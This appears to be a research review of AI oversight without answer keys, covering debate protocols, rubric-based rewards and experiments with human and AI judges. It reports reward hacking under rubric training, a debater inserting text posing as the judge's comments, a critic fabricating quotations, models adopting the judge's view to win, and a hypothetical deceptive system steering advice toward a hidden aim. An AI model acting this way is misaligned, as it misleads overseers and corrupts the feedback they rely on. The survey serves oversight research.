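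The overseer could reduce this problem by giving the extra time and information to the same people, and counting an answer as an error only if the person who gave it takes it back. This keeps the psychologists' values out of the measurement. But people also take back answers because someone persuaded them, or because they heard the arguments in a different order, so taking back an answer doesn't always correct an error.

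If the public's first answers define what is correct, ε is 0 and Bob has nothing to overrule. ε can be larger only if some other standard defines what is correct, and much of the disagreement over these questions is about which standard to use.

One guarantee holds even without a standard of correctness. If Alice wins with ε at 5 percent, the verdict would have been the same even if any 5 percent of the judgements had been different, whether or not those judgements were mistakes. This is true of the diary as well as the drug, but it protects less than it seems to, because value judgements change together. If 300 of the 1,000 questions depend on how privacy is weighed against safety, someone who weighs the two differently may answer all 300 differently, and the guarantee covers only 50 changed answers.

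### One prover and two hundred checks

Chen and colleagues show that robust computations, which tolerate a small fraction of changed answers, can also do without the second debater. Here ε is a fraction of the questions the computation itself asks, so the relevant ones cannot get lost among countless others, as they do in Dai's analogy.

Their simplest protocol for such computations works as follows.

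1. The prover runs the whole of M and records every question with the answer it says a person would give. It sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the record. If the prover later changes an entry, the entry no longer matches the fingerprint.
2. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that M, when it receives the recorded answers, asks the recorded questions and outputs yes.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and has a person answer those questions. It rejects the claim if any answer differs from the record.

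With ε at 1 percent, this takes 200 human answers. If more than one entry in 100 is false, the chance that all 200 checks miss the false ones is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If no more than one in 100 is false, the false entries cannot change the output. Three independent runs reduce that chance to about 0.2 percent. The number of checks stays the same whether M asks ten thousand questions or ten million.

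The fingerprint and the proof are secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version secure against any prover, but its number of checks grows with the number of stages in M at which new questions depend on earlier answers.

The protocol suits the drug review if the result is clear. If 120 of 200 studies favour the drug, 19 judgements (9.5 percent) can change without reversing the majority, so about 21 checks are enough. If 102 studies favour it, only one judgement can change, and the formula gives 400 checks, twice the number of studies.

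This theorem assumes that the human answers are true. The margin ε allows for the prover's lies, so it must also cover any human error. Suppose M tolerates changes to 3 percent of its answers. With a perfect judge, the verifier needs about 67 checks. If people may be wrong on 2 percent of M's questions, only 1 percent is left for the prover's lies, and the verifier needs 200 checks. This 2 percent limit must hold for every set of questions the prover can cause M to ask, because a false early answer can lead M to later questions that people tend to get wrong.

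Random slips cause a different problem. If the person makes a slip on 1 percent of questions, an honest prover passes all 200 checks only about 13 percent of the time. To correct for these slips, the verifier would have to put each of the 200 questions to several people.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example if we rephrase a question or ask several people and take the majority answer, but they leave turning this into a theory as an open problem. A majority vote on each question is not enough, because the prover can choose where to lie. In the contract procedure with 101 lawyers per question, the record contains 8.1 million answers, but the prover can hide a fault by falsifying as few as 51 of them. The formula then gives about 326,000 checks, four times the 80,600 questions M asked without the redundancy.

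### When every answer matters

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that no single-prover protocol can avoid this burden for every computation. In the ROM, or random oracle model, everyone can consult a black box that gives random answers.

To see how the proof works, suppose M applies the odd-number rule to a million answers. If one answer changes, the correct output changes too. A dishonest prover can then send exactly the messages that an honest prover would have sent before the change. The verifier can detect this only by asking the question whose answer changed. If it makes 1,000 checks, its chance of asking that question is one in 1,000, so it accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one. To accept true claims at least two thirds of the time and false ones at most one third of the time, it has to check at least a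 third of the million answers.

Barbara and colleagues prove that for every running time t, there are computations of t steps that no verifier can check with a number of queries that grows more slowly than t. This remains true if the prover and verifier exchange many messages, and if the prover has limited computing power.

The proof uses an oracle whose answers are unrelated to each other, but human answers are related, since someone who calls one clause unclear will probably say the same of a similar clause. The result therefore does not rule out an efficient protocol for human judgement, but such a protocol would have to exploit some known structure in how people answer. For example, Chen and colleagues show that one query is enough if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, but nobody has found a comparable structure in human judgement.

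A second debater gets around the impossibility by pointing to the one false answer, but cannot protect the verdict if the person gets that answer wrong. Debate reduces the work of checking a procedure such as the odd-number rule, but a single human error still reverses that rule's verdict, however many debaters there are. If Irving's protocol lets Bob overrule even one answer, Alice always loses.

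### Learning from misjudged debates

The protocols so far assume that the models already play well. But the models have to learn this from human verdicts, and wrong verdicts can teach them the wrong strategy.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study this as a problem in online learning, where a learner answers questions one at a time and gets feedback after each. In their setup, a proposer suggests a yes or no answer and exchanges arguments with a responder, and then a judge gives a verdict. The two models never see the correct answer. They know what class of judges the judge belongs to, but not exactly how it decides. Lechner and colleagues count how often the proposed answer is wrong. They let the models cooperate to learn as fast as possible, because in some cases competing models keep making mistakes while cooperating ones make at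 most one.

If the judge never errs, the best deterministic strategy makes at most d mistakes, where d depends on the class of possible judges. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d there are classes for which k misjudged debates force every learner to make on the order of kd mistakes. They also give a strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average.

In ordinary online learning, the feedback is supposed to be the correct answer. If it is wrong k times, a good learner makes about k mistakes, plus a term that grows only with the square root of k. For k = 1,000 and a problem of difficulty 10, that is about 1,000 mistakes plus on the order of 100 more. For debate with d = 10, the total can be on the order of 10,000.

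The proof uses a single question and 4d possible arguments. If the correct answer is yes, exactly one of the arguments shows it, and the judge says yes whenever either model uses that argument. If the correct answer is no, the judge always says no. With d = 10, there are 40 arguments, and the models can try two in each debate, so they can try them all in 20 debates. If they alternate between proposing yes and no during those debates, they make at most ten mistakes.

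Now suppose the judge may overlook the decisive argument up to five times. The models then have to try each argument six times before a verdict of no is reliable. This takes 120 debates, and the same strategy can make 60 mistakes. Five errors add so many debates and mistakes because a verdict of no applies only to the two arguments the judge has just heard, and the models have no way to identify the wrong verdicts.

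In another of their examples, every question has the same correct answer, but for each question one of the four possible pairs of arguments misleads the judge. If the models choose arguments at random, the judge is right three times in four, and the models make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long training lasts. If the judge also gets a random third of the debates wrong whatever the models say, the verdicts are right exactly half the time, so they carry no information and the models can only guess.

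These are worst cases, and nobody knows how close real training comes to them. But a systematic error can be worse than a fixed number of misjudged debates, because the judge repeats it whenever the same argument comes up. If the judge in the example with 40 arguments never recognises the decisive one, every verdict is no, as it would be if the correct answer were no. More training would not help the models, and without an answer key the overseer could not tell the two cases apart.

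## What can a verifier check when many answers are acceptable?

If a lease forbids pets, there may be no right answer to whether the tenant can keep a tank of snails. But if the landlord asks a model to draft a better clause, there are several good answers. Both "The tenant may keep no animals of any kind" and "The tenant may keep animals that live in a tank of up to 50 litres" would settle the matter. A request such as "propose an experiment" has even more good answers, so an overseer can't check the model's answer by comparing it with a single right answer.

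### From a function to a relation

A function gives each input one correct output. An open-ended request may have many acceptable answers or none, so we can use a relation instead, which is a set of pairs (x, y) where y is an acceptable answer to the request x. Finding any one acceptable y for a given x is called a search problem.

A search-to-decision reduction solves such a problem by asking only yes-or-no questions. Suppose a conference has 50 talks and 8 time slots, which allows about 10⁴⁵ timetables. The organiser first asks whether any timetable without conflicts exists. If so, she asks whether one exists with the first talk at nine o'clock. If the answer is no, she asks about ten o'clock, and so on until she finds a slot that works. She fixes the talk in that slot and moves on to the next talk. After at most 350 further questions she has a complete timetable, and the order of her questions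 determines which one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on this standard method for long answers, but it would be awkward for the lease. The overseer would have to ask whether some acceptable clause begins with "The", then with "The tenant", and so on. A model would need a complete clause to defend a yes anyway, so it is simpler to have the model state the clause.

### Debate with a witness

A witness is an answer whose acceptability the judging procedure M can check. In debate with a witness, model A first outputs a witness w for the request x. The two models then debate whether M accepts the pair (x, w), using the same protocols as before.

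Theorem 7.1 covers fixed human answers. L is now the set of requests for which M accepts at least one witness. An honest A who has such a witness always wins, and an honest B always wins when M would reject every witness.

Theorem 7.2 covers the case where human answers are random. A request is in L if M accepts some witness with probability above 2/3, and outside L if M accepts each witness with probability below 1/3. In both theorems, the bounds on the chance of winning and on the number of human answers are the same as without a witness.

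But the theorems assume that the honest model already has a witness, so they don't cover finding one. If A loses, there may be no acceptable answer, or A may have failed to find one.

Read literally, the soundness guarantee also doesn't cover what the landlord wants to know, which is whether this particular clause is acceptable. It applies only to requests with no acceptable answer, and almost every request for a clause has one. The proof does provide this guarantee, because the debate is about the pair (x, w). If we apply the earlier theorems to such pairs, an honest B can defeat a bad clause even when good ones exist. With random human answers, however, a clause that M accepts half of the time falls in the gap and could win or lose.

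A's victory therefore certifies that this answer passes M, but not that it is the best answer or the only one that passes. Two debates could certify clauses that contradict each other, and both verdicts would be correct.

If M can rank any two clauses, an overseer who wants the best one could let B propose a better clause, as in the debate about vacations. A's win would then show only that B had no better clause to offer.

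### A rubric for a clause

Somebody still has to write M. Developers who train models on open-ended tasks often use a rubric, a list of narrower criteria that a judge, usually another language model, checks one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each request, based on a reference answer. The reward for an answer is

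r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Their weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Applied to two drafts of the pet clause, they might work like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Draft 1 | Draft 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant can tell whether snails are allowed | 1.0 | no | yes |
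| The clause gives the consequences of breaking the rule | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| It names the person who can grant exceptions | 0.7 | yes | no |
| It has fewer than 100 words | 0.3 | yes | no |
| It avoids contradicting the clause about tanks | 0.9 | yes | yes |

Both drafts earn 2.9 out of 3.9 points, or 74 percent. Draft 1 loses points for not settling the question about the snails but gains them back for being short and naming a contact.

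Gunjal and colleagues used such rubrics to train a model with 7 billion parameters. In their most successful version, the judge saw the whole rubric but gave a single rating instead of adding up points. Compared with training on ratings given without a rubric, this improved results by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using the same criteria for every request worked less well because they missed what each request required.

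GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from answers that suit this particular judge. This doesn't explain the result on the multiple-choice test, which has an answer key.

### Rubrics for research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on a task closer to "propose an experiment". A language model extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each of thousands of published papers. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read before they use software tools. About half of its criteria restate demands in the goal, such as full automation, and the rest add requirements that the goal doesn't mention, such as a way to decide when to stop editing.

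A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans using criteria that were not given to the model in training. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, including "No overlooked flaws". Any plan longer than 750 words lost a full point, because longer plans otherwise score higher on rubrics.

Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70 percent of comparisons and scored it 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They found the trained model's plans sounder but less feasible. These ratings are better evidence than a rubric score because the experts judged how useful each plan would be to a graduate student.

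The experts also rated 84 percent of the criteria as necessary for a good plan. Some of the others may rule out good plans. One criterion for the documentation goal requires a trial-and-error method, presumably because the published paper used one, but another method might work just as well. *PaperGym* raises the opposite concern, that a plan can earn points by paraphrasing the goal if the goal and the criteria come from the same text. A rubric can thus be stricter than the relation it stands for on some criteria and looser on others.

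### When scores rise and answers get worse

Training pushes a model toward whatever the rubric rewards, including answers that exploit the rubric's flaws. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked trained models with a panel of three frontier models. In a medical experiment with an accurate training judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of requests when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when it did not.

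On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics reward. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6 percent rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it could mislead. They note that their evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the panel consists of models, which may share blind spots.

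A second problem arose with a less accurate judge, which misapplied the rubric. Early in medical training, the whole panel rejected 39 percent of the criteria for which the judge had newly given credit, and by the end it rejected 65 percent. A better judge would help with these errors, but not with the problem in the first experiment, where the rubric itself favoured worse answers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up points. In its main medical experiment, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. But the model's score on separate physician-written criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

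Before any training, the paper also measured what the reward encouraged. Mentioning a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points.

Its proposed remedy is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if an answer meets every criterion in it. In the lease example, suppose one group contains the criteria about snails, consequences and contradictions, and the other contains the remaining two. Draft 1 then falls from 74 to 26 percent, while Draft 2 stays at 74. But the choice of groups matters. If we move the criterion about consequences to the second group, Draft 1, which leaves the snails unsettled, scores 51 percent and Draft 2 scores 49.

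Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. With these changes, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The paper explains that the untrained model's cautious answers do well on these criteria but miss most of the rubric. The problem also depends on the task, since judges without a rubric preferred the trained model's answers in writing and dialogue.

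In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random part of the rubric at each training step so that no single shortcut is always rewarded. In their medical experiment with the full rubric, the score given by a stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72 percent. In science, removing 30 to 50 percent of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by up to 7 points. That score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout, so the method reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

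Other proposals change the rubric or how it produces a reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective criteria before training. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) finds that some aspects of quality decline while the total score rises, and makes answers compete on each aspect separately.

*RLAC* (2025) comes closest to debate with a witness. One model writes an answer, a critic names one criterion that the answer probably fails, and a validator checks only that criterion. The critic earns the reward if the answer fails that check, and the writer earns it otherwise. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion.

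After this training, 88.9 percent of the facts in eight-sentence biographies were correct, compared with 86.7 percent for a method that checks every fact and needs 5.7 times as many checks. The validator could look up those facts in Wikipedia, but for a pet clause, a person or a model would have to judge the disputed criterion. The critic could then benefit from choosing criteria that this judge tends to get wrong.

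### Who chooses among the answers that pass?

Even a perfect M would leave the model free to choose among acceptable answers. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 leases, and either a strict or a lenient pet clause would be acceptable in each. If the model always writes the strict clause, every clause correctly passes, but the model has in effect introduced a policy against pets that nobody requested or approved.

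If someone asks an untrusted system for a good enough solution, the system may pick one that also serves another purpose. The forum post *How to safely use an optimizer* described a version of this problem in 2024. Pfau and Irving call it the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search* (2025). They consider tasks where no single answer can cause a catastrophe but a pattern across many answers could do harm.

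In the main example, researchers ask an AI system which experiments to run first. Each piece of advice is sound, but a deceptive system might consistently leave out things the researchers have overlooked.

A commenter objected that this example isn't really about free choices, because if people could recognise the missing point, advice that mentions it would score higher in a direct comparison, and the system would just be underperforming. They thought the central case was an answer that does well on everything people can check and also serves another aim. The reply was that the problems differ when the missing point is hard to explain to people, or when the harm appears only across many answers that nobody examines together.

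Pfau and Irving state the problem formally. Each answer has a visible reward between 0 and 1, and the system may also have a hidden aim S that the overseer doesn't know. They look for a training game in which the system earns nearly as much visible reward as it could otherwise, but can't reliably do well on S.

Demanding a particular acceptable answer, such as the first in alphabetical order, would remove the choice. The search-to-decision reduction would find that answer if each question were about the next letter. But proving that no earlier answer is acceptable can be much harder than finding an acceptable one, and the first answer might barely be acceptable.

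Theorists have a related method that accepts only answers whose hash, a scrambled numerical summary, starts with a certain number of zeros. Pfau and Irving reject it because finding such an answer takes too long when there are many free choices. AISI points out that a system could reword the same proposal until it passed. The restriction would have to apply to the substance of the answer.

### A game that punishes favourites

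Pfau and Irving propose to make the system choose at random by training it in a zero-sum game between two models, Alice and Bob.

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that marks some possible answers as bad.
2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If Bob's rule doesn't mark it, Alice wins.
4. If the rule does mark it, Bob wins if he can produce an unmarked answer with a similar visible reward. Otherwise Alice wins.

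Bob doesn't have to know which answers are harmful. Suppose ten research plans are equally good by the visible reward. Bob's best strategy is to mark nine of them, so Alice wins only if she picks the tenth. If she is equally likely to pick each plan, she wins 10 percent of the time, whichever plan he leaves unmarked. If she picks one plan half of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, Bob leaves one of those nine unmarked, and she wins less than 6 percent of the time.

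Pfau and Irving argue that the game has only one equilibrium if both players have unlimited computing power and the visible reward is either 0 or 1. In that equilibrium, Bob picks the unmarked answer at random, and Alice is equally likely to choose any answer with the top reward. If the only possible answers in the lease example were the strict clause and the lenient one, about 500 of the 1,000 leases would have the strict one, and a hidden preference for strict clauses would have no effect.

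To say how often Alice's answers would be good, they add the assumption that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar visible reward. This might hold if each bad answer is a good one with a subtle flaw that someone could remove. They conclude that at least half of Alice's answers would then be good, but that conclusion seems to require a different good answer for each bad one. If one good plan had nine flawed variants with the same visible reward, and Alice was equally likely to choose any of the ten, she would choose a bad one nine times in ten.

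The equilibrium has a practical limitation too. Pfau and Irving acknowledge that developers would reach the same equilibrium by rewarding a model for being as random as possible among the best answers. They expect that optimum to be out of reach for most tasks. Short of it, a model can become more random in its wording while recommending the same experiment every time.

Pfau and Irving hope the game will work better if Bob's rules have to come from short prompts. A prompt marks an answer if a language model assigns it a lower probability with the prompt than without. Short prompts can describe differences such as "recommends cheap experiments" but not arbitrary changes of wording, so training could concentrate on differences that matter. They leave open how the game behaves when computing power is limited, and warn that Alice and Bob might cooperate if they share hidden aims.

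### Would the game make a good model worse?

Another objection concerns an Alice who would otherwise give only good answers. If Bob's rules can identify harmful answers, he can reverse them to mark all the harmless ones. Alice then has to give harmful answers some of the time to avoid losing. The commenter saw no way to reduce harmful answers from half of the time to almost none, and thought the proposal failed for this reason.

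One author replied that few of Bob's possible rules would have anything to do with safety. Against a harmless Alice, Bob would mostly use rules about other features, such as which paper a research proposal builds on. If Alice did pursue a hidden aim, he would use rules that work against it. The author doubted that the game could make harmful answers rare in cases such as security flaws in code, but thought it could stop them from all serving the same aim.

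This weaker goal fits the lease example, where one strict clause does no harm but a thousand might. It doesn't help when a single bad answer is enough to cause harm.

### Staying close to what people would write

The same commenter preferred to keep the model close to human behaviour. A person takes over partway through one of the model's answers and continues it as well and as safely as possible. Developers train a second model to imitate such continuations, and then penalise the first model for departing from them. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

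Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/h(y)),

where p(y) is the model's probability of continuing with y and h(y) is the imitator's. Suppose people would write the strict clause in half of all leases. A model that always writes it then has a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, per lease, while a model that matches the human mix has none.

Unlike the game, this method discourages answers that a person would be unlikely to give, and the commenter expects these to include many harmful ones. But it also preserves people's habits. If people write the strict clause 90 percent of the time, a model that always writes it receives a penalty of only about 0.11.

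The author who replied agreed that such a penalty would be worth adding and might even be the better method if capable people were cheaply available. But the author had in mind AI systems that do research at or above human level, and developers may not find people who can continue that work well enough to be worth imitating. The penalty would also be large for a model that proposed an excellent experiment no person would have thought of, because the imitator would assign that experiment a very low probability.

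## What have experiments shown about overseeing questions without an answer key?

Researchers usually test whether debate helps judges by comparing the share of correct verdicts before and after it, which requires an answer key. Suppose 60 of 100 judges say before a debate that a father was wrong to read his daughter's diary, and 75 say so afterward. Without a key, nobody can tell whether the debate corrected those 15 judges or misled them.

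Most experiments therefore use questions that have an answer and hide it from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain this choice as a trade-off, because people tend to hold stronger beliefs about subjects such as politics, where questions often have no verifiable answer. An experiment on such subjects could show whether a debate changes people's minds but not whether they judge better afterwards, so it would not tell a developer whether their verdicts make good training feedback. Carro and colleagues plan a separate study of subjective questions, using other measures such as bias and fairness.

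### Changing one's mind and being right

The 2026 experiment used 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded research into them and then gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one statement each, in three turns of at most 100 words. Each human judge picked a statement, read one debate and picked again.

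With debate, the share of judges who answered correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, or from 38 to 53 of 92 judges. Another group of judges questioned a single AI consultant, which argued for the false statement half of the time, and their share of right answers fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The gain from debate is statistically significant but less solid than it looks. The debate group started below the 46 right answers that guessing would produce on average, and about one group of guessers in eleven would get 53 or more.

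Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent accuracy after reading the debates, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. Without the answer key, Carro and colleagues would have seen that both models changed some of their answers, but not which model had improved.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a contested subject, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on it and 34 sceptics to judge claims, such as how well different masks work. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim, citing sources, and the judge could question them. Across 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. Across 448 sessions with a single consultant, it went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

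The abstract also gives a figure of 15.2 percent for judges with mainstream views, which is the gap between their final accuracy after debate (71.1 percent) and after consultancy (55.9 percent). This is easy to mistake for the improvement from debate itself, which was 6.9 points. For sceptics, the gap between debate and consultancy was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

Judges with mainstream views switched their answer in 38 percent of consultancy sessions and 24 percent of debates, but consultancy made them less accurate while debate made them more accurate. An overseer who knew only how often judges switched might have concluded that consultancy worked better.

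These claims are controversial in a different sense from the question about the diary, because experts had checked each one against journal articles. The difference also affects how we should read a second experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which GPT-4o played the part of each human judge, with the same background and beliefs. These AI judges reached 78.5 percent accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1 percent for the people, but they agreed with the people they imitated on only 66 percent of the same debates. For claims like the one about masks, the answer key shows that departing from the human verdict was, on balance, an improvement. The diary question has no key, so if a model departed from Ruth's verdict, we couldn't tell whether it had seen something she missed or had only imitated her badly.

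### Debates about right and wrong

For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 subjective questions with no answer key, most of them moral. In one, a scientist must decide whether to continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

They first asked four models for their views on each question several times, in different words. They dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145 questions. The models then debated each other in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, arguing both for and against the views they had given.

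All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. They count a model as lying when it argues against what it believes, whether or not the belief is true.

The experiment does not rule out another explanation, which is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, already favoured the side the debaters believed in. The judge picked the same side of a given question about 85 percent of the time, whichever models were debating, so it seems to have had views of its own, which nobody measured. It may share the debaters' views on questions such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications that they do not have. If so, the side a model believes in would win even if lying were easy.

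A second measure gave the opposite result. GPT-5 compared single arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides, without being told which side the model believed. It rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems. Without an answer key, they could not check whether winning debates or high ratings went with the truth.

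In some debates, the models could choose their side after reading a description of a judge who would probably disagree with them. They often chose the judge's view over their own, but rarely did so without the description. If developers train models on verdicts about moral questions, the models may learn to predict the judge's view and defend it.

To study what AI systems say in such debates, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, had five AI systems debate each of 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions. A program estimated how far each argument appealed to each of ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. On average, an AI debate drew on 5.4 to 5.6 of the ten values, compared with 4.9 for a human debate.

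The difference was clearer within a single turn. To measure it they used entropy,

H = −Σ P(v) · log P(v),

where P(v) is the share of the turn's appeal that goes to value v. Entropy is 0 if a turn appeals to one value only, and it grows as the appeal spreads. Human turns had an average entropy of 1.25 and AI turns 1.47 to 1.55. This is like going from 3.5 equally weighted values per turn to between 4.3 and 4.7.

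The team also asked 120 judges from university debate teams to rate the debates without telling them which were human. On a seven-point scale, GPT-5.4 scored 6.0 for making its values clear, and the human debaters scored 5.8. But when the judges compared a human debate with an AI one, they found the human debate more focused 74 percent of the time. They may have guessed which was which, since they gave the human debates 6.4 for resembling a human debate and no AI system more than 5.1.

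Li and colleagues do not treat focus as a measure of quality. In a debate about the diary, an AI system might bring up privacy, health, trust and family duty in one turn, where a human debater would stay with privacy. This could help the judge see more of the issue or obscure the main disagreement. Finding out would require knowing which verdict was better, but the experiment did not ask the judges for verdicts on the topics.

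### Training with the answers hidden

The experiments described so far used models that were already trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model through debate on competition mathematics. The model wrote a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob. A weaker model then judged eight times whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. These rewards did not depend on the true answers, but the researchers used those answers to measure the effects of the training.

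When they trained Alice without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. She had learned to win over the judge, for example by inserting comments that posed as the judge's own. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 percent

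of the gap. In absolute terms this is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and so does not know when to stop training. If accuracy stays near its peak, the timing matters much less.

In early runs, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer because the judge was biased towards long texts, and he won almost every debate while accuracy collapsed. The team fixed this by limiting his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. He still used bold type and capital letters, and with a weaker judge he made up quotations from Alice's solution. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to sway the judge unless something restrains it. However, some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the word limit prevents Bob from explaining them fully.

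In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that they mostly do not mind what Bob does, even if he lies. Developers would keep only Alice's first answer, and Bob's purpose is to make her give one that survives attack. They distinguish crisp tasks, where a program can check success, from fuzzy ones, where success depends partly or wholly on judgement. Mathematics is crisp, but they hope to use debate for fuzzy tasks such as writing and open-ended research.

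The result gives some reason for that hope, because it shows that an opponent can keep training from drifting towards whatever pleases the judge. But mathematics may have made this easier. Besides pointing out skipped steps, Bob learned to quibble about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles rarely won him a majority of the eight verdicts. In the lease that forbids pets, an objection about what "pet" means looks much like a quibble, but the dispute about the snails depends on it. A judge who did well in mathematics by learning to ignore such objections would do badly on the lease.

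The researchers also relied on the true answers to measure accuracy, even though the rewards didn't use them. Without these answers, they could have seen that Bob was winning almost every debate, but not that accuracy had collapsed or that it recovered under the word limit. A team training models to draft leases would have to choose a word limit without being able to check whether it improved the leases.

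Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without verifiable answers. They expect judges to find it harder on such tasks to tell a sound argument from a flattering or merely plausible one.

### Agreement with experts

If there are no true answers, researchers can measure how well a model predicts what experts would say. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to predict which proposal in each pair a researcher preferred.

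The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Another experienced researcher would agree an estimated 77 percent of the time. No other model did clearly better than chance. With so many models, the best score may be partly luck. If each model had fixed preferences unrelated to the researchers', there could still be about an even chance that one would reach 60 percent on 92 pairs. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when it could reason for longer, and by the same amount when it scored one proposal at a time, which luck explains less well.

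The human figure of 77 percent depends heavily on how Baig and colleagues selected the pairs. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time. Afterwards, they agreed 49 percent of the time across all judgements. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68 percent, only for judgements about which a researcher felt strongly confident, which made up 65 of 353 comparisons. The test uses only strongly confident judgements where the two scores differed by at least two points. For a typical pair of proposals, there may be no expert view for a model to match.

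There is some support for relying on judges' confidence. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judges. But the questions in that experiment had answers. On the diary question, a judge may be confident because they care deeply about privacy.

Discussion is riskier. In the same experiment, panels of seven copies of one AI model discussed each debate after reading it. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time but a wrong one only 8.6 percent, so discussion increased the panels' agreement without improving their accuracy. Baig and colleagues guarded against this by comparing each researcher with two others who had held a separate discussion.

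A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about six minutes reading and scoring each proposal and four more discussing it. Some of the models' errors seem to come from misunderstanding the task. Each proposal answered a question about safety research, and the models focused on how well it did so, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

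*IdeaTaste* (2026) judges research proposals by what researchers went on to do rather than by their stated opinions. AI agents read the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The study compared these with the papers the same community published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions researchers pursued than the concrete approaches they took.

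A proposal that matches no later paper could be a bad idea or a good one that everyone overlooked. Experts who reviewed proposals and papers without knowing their source rated these proposals lowest, so most were probably bad ideas. But the experts may share the habits that led their field to pass over those ideas.

### Four substitutes for the missing key

| Substitute | What it can establish | How it could mislead |
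|---|---|---|
| Hidden key on other questions | Whether judges reach true answers more often | The method may work only where there is a true answer to find |
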